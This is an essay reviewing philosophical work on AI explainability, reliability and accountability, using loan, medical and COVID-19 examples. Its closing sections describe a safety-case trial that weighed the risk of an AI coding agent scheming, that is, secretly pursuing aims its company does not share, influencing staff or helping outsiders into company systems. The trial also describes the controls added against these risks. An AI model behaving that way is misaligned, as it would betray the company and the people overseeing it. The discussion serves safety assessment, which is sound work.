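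Even if the figure were right, Laura could not tell from it whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's maths. Freiesleben and colleagues limit their claims to associations, except in special cases, such as when researchers have measured everything needed to distinguish a cause from other possible causes. Their proposal is therefore compatible with Oh and Jin's argument, which concerns causes and mechanisms.

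It also assumes that the data are a fair sample of the phenomenon. If researchers applied a property descriptor to Dataset I, they could find that patients whose X-rays have certain markers are more likely to have COVID-19. That would be true of the combined collections, but not of patients in general. A margin of error calculated from the same images would not account for this difference.

### Where the deciding evidence comes from

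Boge and Mosig adopt a framework by Schuhmacher and colleagues for getting from an explanation to a claim about causes. Researchers usually train and test a network on data from one experiment, so the explanation may reflect peculiarities of that experiment. Under the framework, they combine the explanation with what their field already knows, form a hypothesis about the phenomenon, and test it with new experiments.

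The history of scurvy shows why the new experiments have to be well chosen. The naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later gave its sailors a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because suppliers had boiled the juice or stored it in copper, and the navy had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The early successes fitted both "citrus juice cures scurvy" and "something in fresh lemons cures scurvy". Only a case such as boiled juice could distinguish the two. The identification of vitamin C in the 1930s explained the failures.

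Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power to say what makes a test informative. For a hypothesis *H* and a result *R*, it is:

power = (P(*H* | *R*) − P(*H* | not *R*)) / (P(*H* | *R*) + P(*H* | not *R*))

Here P(*H* | *R*) is the probability of the hypothesis given the result. The measure runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the two ideas about scurvy are equally likely at first, and that boiled juice has a 90% chance of failing if the cure is a delicate substance and a 10% chance if any citrus juice will do. The first idea then becomes 90% likely if the juice fails and 10% likely if it works. Its power to explain a failure is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8, and the rival idea's is −0.8.

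Now suppose that the networks that read lungs and shoulders each have a 90% chance of doing well at the next hospital. The two remain equally likely whatever happens there, so the power is 0. This is a numerical version of Oh and Jin's second case, and the power would stay 0 however many such hospitals the researchers tried.

AlphaFold2 offers a more informative comparison. It predicts a protein's final shape without describing how the protein folds, and it gives a confidence score for each part of the shape. In a 2022 study that Boge and Mosig discuss, Guo and colleagues interpreted these scores as a measure of flexibility, with low scores indicating parts that move around. The network alone could not be used to confirm this interpretation, since a score might also be low because the training data included few similar proteins. For outside evidence, Guo and colleagues compared the scores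 with simulations of how proteins move. Simulations are models too, so measurements of real proteins would be stronger evidence. The confidence score is also one of the network's own outputs, not a post-hoc explanation of the network.

The diabetes study by Lukas Klein and colleagues (2026) is closer to what Oh and Jin have in mind, because its hypothesis came from explanations of a network. The outside evidence was the measured distances between fat cells and hormone-producing cells in the pancreas. These measurements support an association between short distances and type 2 diabetes, but they do not establish whether nearby fat cells contribute to the disease, the disease changes the tissue, or something else causes both. To find out, researchers would need, for example, to follow the tissue over time or change the fat cells experimentally and see whether hormone production changes.

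## Who needs to understand a model, and how well?

Scientists have to find out what a network relies on, if only to know what to test next. Most people who use a model or live with its decisions want something else, such as a correct diagnosis or a fair hearing, which they may be able to get without understanding the model.

### Is understanding needed at all?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan denies that AI systems should have to be interpretable. Pedeferri (2021) summarises her argument in *Against Interpretability*. Calling a model interpretable means that people can understand it, but doesn't specify whether they should understand its prediction, its inner workings, or the reasons that would justify the prediction. A person who asks a colleague why she gave a certain answer does not want to hear how her neurons fired. Similarly, tracing the signals that led a network to an output does not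 show that the output was justified. Krishnan adds that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness, and may overlook other ways to achieve them.

Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which justify the act. They think a good explanation should supply motivating reasons, and that post-hoc methods supply at most normative ones. A post-hoc explanation could then show that a refusal was reasonable without showing what produced it.

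Kim's example of an imagined bank illustrates Krishnan's point about other means. Fake applications exposed the discrimination before anybody understood the mortgage system. Repairing the system is harder, because a bank that did not know names were linked to postal areas might delete the names and leave the postal areas in.

Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. The argument is also weaker for people whose goal is understanding itself. The economist wants to understand why borrowers default, and she would not learn that from a guarantee that the model is fair and accurate.

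### Relying on a model without understanding it

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends computational reliabilism, the theory that a person is justified in believing a model's output if and only if it was produced by a reliable system, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. People can judge whether a system is reliable from "reliability indicators", which lie outside the model. Durán compares this to trusting a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, its user knows how to observe with it, and other scientists can judge what the user reports.

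Durán groups the indicators into three kinds:

- **Technical performance:** for example, how developers collected the data, and whether they checked the outputs against known cases.
- **Scientific practice:** whether the system uses sound concepts and theories, and whether experts in the subject helped to build it.
- **Social acceptance:** whether other researchers have replicated the results and found them consistent with what their field knows.

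The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses, would have failed on the technical indicators. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to prevent a software fault from causing harm. An inspector could have discovered all this without finding the fault itself.

Accuracy is only one indicator of a model's reliability. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces, and reported that it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social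 conditions, and nothing in criminology supports inferring criminality from the distance between someone's eyes.

Durán argues that looking inside this network would not have helped, since the functions that compute an output cannot also justify believing it. That seems too strong. An explanation showing that the network relied on shirt collars, for example, would have been a good reason to reject it. Durán mentions a reply of this kind in a footnote. He can reject the face network without an explanation because its only inputs were faces. The COVID-19 networks, however, used chest X-rays, which are a reasonable input. Their poor results at other hospitals were a warning, but it took explanations and altered images to identify the markers as one of the causes.

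### When conditions change

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that people can be justified in believing an opaque model. An expert bird-watcher who recognizes a pink-spotted flycatcher is justified in her belief, even though she can't say how her brain identified it. But they warn that a reliable method can fail when its surroundings change. For example, dragonflies find water by the way it polarizes light. Crude oil polarizes light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck.

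Durán can answer this in principle because he defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which he explicitly says is more than a track record. The dragonfly's method is reliable over ponds, and oil pools fall outside its range. But users still have to know a method's appropriate range and notice when conditions have moved outside it.

Suppose the lender's model correctly predicts repayment for 95% of applicants with debts of 20 or less and 60% of those with larger debts. If 900 of 1,000 applicants are in the lower group, the model is right about 855 of them and 60 of the others, or 91.5% overall. Now suppose prices rise, and half of the next 1,000 applicants have debts above 20. The model is right about 475 in the lower group and 300 in the other, so its overall accuracy falls to 77.5%, although its accuracy within each group hasn't changed.

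The lender might never find out, because it lends to nobody with a debt above 20 and so never sees which of those people would have repaid. Smart and colleagues recommend regularly checking that a model still fits the population it serves, which the lender can do without understanding the model. But a lender that knows about the debt limit also knows which change to watch for. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar view of medicine, holding that opacity matters to the extent that it threatens a model's performance on new patients or the decisions clinicians make with it.

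A model with high overall accuracy can still make rare errors that do great harm. Durán credits Paul Humphreys with the point that a system's reliability depends on how serious its mistakes are as well as how frequent.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Smart and colleagues' main objection is that a model's reliability can justify believing its output but is not enough to justify acting on it when the action seriously affects someone. The person affected must also be able to contest the decision, and somebody must be accountable for it. For example, courts have used risk scores to help decide who stays in prison. A prisoner cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances, and the rearrest rate for his group does not explain why he in particular would be rearrested. Smart and colleagues want institutions to provide human procedures for challenging such models' outputs.

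An appeals officer who can overrule the model could provide some of this without understanding how it works. But people need to know what to contest. The applicant's neighbour, with an income of 60 and a debt of 25, might appeal by sending in more payslips, which would be useless because his income played no part in the refusal. He needs to know which condition he failed, though not the model's weights.

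*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications over six years and found neither a consensus nor a trend on whether clinical AI must be explainable. One reason may be that the writers are thinking of explanations for different people.

### Six roles and four questions

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches people in different roles to the questions they need to ask. He takes the questions from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that explaining an information-processing system means saying what it does, why it does that, how it does it, and where in the machine or brain this happens. The roles come from a list by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who also used a loan system as their example.

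| Role | At the lender | Main question | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Clerk who enters the figures | What | Which figures to enter, in what format, and which output to pass on |
| Executor | Loan officer who decides | Why | That a score of 27 means too much risk |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why | Which facts about her led to the refusal |
| Data-subject | Past borrower in the training records | Why | Which of his details the system holds |
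| Examiner | Regulator | Why | Whether the model associates, say, foreign birth with risk |
| Creator | Engineer | How | Which internal variables turn inputs into outputs |

A trained model follows some rule from inputs to outputs. Zednik uses "why" in a special sense, in which asking why the model does what it does means asking which regularity in the world this rule tracks, such as a relationship between people's debts and whether they repay. In a well-known story, which Zednik thinks is probably untrue, a network correctly distinguished pictures of friendly tanks from pictures of enemy ones, but it did so by the weather, because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Zednik concludes that many people need to examine the world rather than the inside of the network.

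Zednik's why-question is therefore about how a model relates to its target phenomenon, which is not always what a refused applicant wants to know. If the lender's limit of 20 arose only because records were sparse, no regularity among borrowers corresponds to it, and the question has no satisfactory answer. The neighbour can still fully understand why the lender refused him, but a regulator would want to know that the limit reflected nothing about borrowers.

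The table also makes the match between roles and questions look neater than it is. Zednik assigns questions about what goes in and comes out mainly to operators. But if a clerk mistypes an applicant's debt, the applicant has more reason than the clerk to ask what was entered. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects that Zednik considers only what people need to know and leaves out social and ethical values. It proposes adjusting explanations to the risks and consequences of each use. People may ask the same kind of question about a refused loan and a bad film recommendation, but only the loan applicant has much of a claim to an answer.

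### Will the patient regain consciousness?

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, begin with purposes instead of roles. They define a model or prediction as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences needed for the purpose under discussion. In their example, a man called Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he says that he doesn't understand it. His purpose has changed from using the fridge to repairing it.

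Nyrup and Robinson's medical example is a model developed at a military hospital in Beijing. It uses brain scans and a few clinical details to predict whether patients with a disorder of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months, and it was right about 88% of patients in outside data. Eight patients regained consciousness after doctors had given them scores low enough for a family to withdraw life support legally. The model correctly predicted recovery for seven of them. Its developers said it had "good interpretability". For any such claim, Nyrup and Robinson ask who needs to understand the model, what for, which inferences they must be able to draw, and who will give them the information.

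The answers differ for the people around one patient.

| | This prediction | The model | Recovery of consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | As a test case, especially if it is wrong | How it uses the scans, and sometimes how its parts produce the result | Enough to recognise a shortcut |
| Doctor | Whether it can be trusted for this patient | Which patients it was tested on, and where it fails | In depth, but mostly from medical training |
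| Patient, or the family | What it means, and how often such predictions are wrong | Very little | Enough to know what recovery would involve |
| Scientist | As one observation among many | Which features of the scans it relies on | In depth, since this is the aim |

The family only needs to know how likely the patient is to recover given the model's prediction, but the 88% alone is not enough to work this out. Suppose the model is right about 88% of patients who recover and 88% of those who do not. In a hospital where 25 of every 100 patients recover, it wrongly predicts no recovery for 3 patients and correctly predicts it for 66. A patient with that prediction has a 3 in 69 chance of recovering, or about 4%. In a hospital where 75 of every 100 recover, the figures are 9 and 22, and the chance is 29%. The doctor has to know the hospital's recovery rate, but neither the doctor nor the family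 has to know how the network processes a scan.

Evidence from practice supports this division. Nyrup and Robinson describe a team that built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians were not interested in what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know which data the tool used, how its makers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, call this an institutional explanation and consider it essential for justifying a doctor's use of such a system. They think many post-hoc explanations are more useful to engineers.

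Doctors may sometimes need more. *Explainable AI in healthcare* reports that many people in healthcare need causal explanations, which post-hoc methods often cannot provide. In the Beijing case, a doctor who withdraws treatment from patients with poor predictions will see those predictions come true, and the model's record will look better than it should. To notice this, she has to understand how her decisions affect recovery. No explanation of the model would include that, because it is a fact about the patients and the hospital.

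### Relative to the person or to the question?

Páez holds that a doctor's understanding of a model and a computer scientist's are not comparable. If he is right, understanding is relative to the person. But suppose we ask both of them whether the lender would approve someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 25. The answer is no, so either of them who says yes has misunderstood the model. Their understanding may be hard to compare only because they usually face different questions.

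Nyrup and Robinson's fridge example supports this reading. Once Mo has raised the question of repair, whether Jill understands the fridge depends on whether she can repair it, even if she has no interest in doing so. The purpose sets the standard, and people either meet it or fall short by some amount. People differ in the information they need to meet it. An engineer may need only the two-line rule, while an applicant may need several worked examples.

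Someone still has to choose the question an explanation should answer. A lender might say that applicants only need advice on how to get a loan next time, while an applicant might want to challenge the refusal. Nyrup and Robinson think their framework helps by making such disagreements visible, but it does not settle them. Under their definition, the people discussing whether a system is explainable set the purpose of the explanation, and the audience's wishes count only if those people discuss them. A lender and a regulator could therefore agree that a model was explainable to applicants without asking what applicants wanted to know. A later version of the framework, described in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026), treats explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information, which gives the audience more chance to raise its own questions.

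### Understanding enough to be responsible

Some people need to understand a model because they will have to answer for what it does. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over autonomous systems such as weapons and self-driving cars. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

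This requires understanding both the system and its surroundings. A lending manager with that understanding would know that the model refuses everyone with a debt above 20, and that rising prices could therefore exclude many people who would have repaid. She would not need to know which units impose the limit.

Receiving a post-hoc explanation is poor evidence that a manager understands a model as well as she needs to. People often feel that they understand a model after seeing explanations but can predict its outputs little better than before. The explanation may also leave out what she needs to know. She could read a correct account of every refusal of an applicant with a debt of 20 or less and never learn about the debt limit, and no account of the model's inputs and outputs would cover what happens to the people it refuses. She might learn what she needs from test results and complaints,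 without any post-hoc explanation.

The explanation she received can still affect whether she is to blame. If she received the full rule and did not read it, she could have understood the model and has no excuse. If she received only "income minus debt", with a statement that it was 96% accurate, whoever gave it to her is partly responsible. The tracing condition also leaves a difficulty in large organisations, where an engineer may know about the limit and a branch manager may know the customers, but nobody knows both.

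### Assessing the person who decides

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose requiring decision-makers to demonstrate their understanding. The paper concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this no longer follows, because companies work under time pressure and AI can write documents that look coherent without anybody understanding them.

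They identify four things that a decision-maker has to understand:

- **Safety justification:** the claims, argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy.
- **System-in-context:** the system, its controls and the environment it will work in.
- **Decision-in-frame:** what the decision is for, and what follows if it is wrong.
- **Frame selection:** why this is the decision to make, and not some alternative.

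The last of these acts as a gate, since someone could understand the other three perfectly and still be answering the wrong question.

Under the proposal, experts write an Understanding Basis, which sets out why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. The decision-maker then uses this document to write a personal statement, whose main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". To support the claim, she has to show for each of the four objects that she can reason about it, explain it, predict how the case would change, challenge it and say how to revise it. The suggested tests include defending the case without help from AI and responding to a plausible but flawed AI-generated argument.

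Nobody can grasp everything directly, so the statement also has a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. For each entry, she records whether the decision depends on it. A manager deciding whether to adopt the lender's model might write:

| Item | Her grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the weights produce a score | None | No, if tests cover the expected applicants | Records the gap and goes on |
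| Whether the limit of 20 reflects real defaults | Partial | Yes | Finds out, relies on an expert and says why, or does not decide |

Barrett and colleagues take the idea of felicitous falsehoods from Elgin. A felicitous falsehood is a deliberate inaccuracy that must reveal something a more accurate account would obscure, unlike a working assumption, which may turn out to be true. The experts have to list the simplifications in the safety case and show that each is true enough for the decision.

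### What the trial showed

A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They played the roles of experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its code, and the team considered the risk of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims the company does not share. The team chose Gemini 2.5 because Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming.

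RobotCorp could not rely on that argument. The argument depended on Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean more than a billion dollars, whereas RobotCorp considered a single death or a loss of over $10 million unacceptable. The team therefore added controls on the code and physical limits on the robots. It also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with one about whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

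The team examined four simplifications from Google DeepMind's case and found no felicitous falsehoods among them. One was the assumption that an AI's ability to act unnoticed can be judged by comparison with a human's. Three of the four lacked sufficient evidence and became objections to the case, and the team had already replaced the other. So in this trial the concept helped expose bad simplifications, but its use in defending good ones remains untested. The team also compared its case with guidance on employees who betray their employers and found risks it had missed, such as the AI influencing staff or helping an outsider get into the company's systems.

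Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method drives the engineering as well as documenting it. The changes at RobotCorp partly support this, but no other team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case, so the trial cannot show how many of the changes required the new method. Writing the personal statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case. The tests of understanding were designed but not given to anyone, and it is unknown whether a chief executive who passed would make better decisions than one who failed.

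The team also sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superhuman AI. In that case, the experts would have to justify claims about a category of future systems, mostly from theory and indirect evidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest that an inability to understand such a system may itself be a useful thing to understand.

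The same possibility arises in ordinary companies. Barrett and colleagues allow a decision-maker to rely on other people's understanding if she can say why that is warranted. They describe a chief executive who relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers, but they leave open what would justify such a chain. The tracing condition suggests that at least one person in the chain must understand what the system can do and what may follow from using it. If the chief executive finds that nobody does, and her decision depends on that understanding, she has a reason not to deploy the system.
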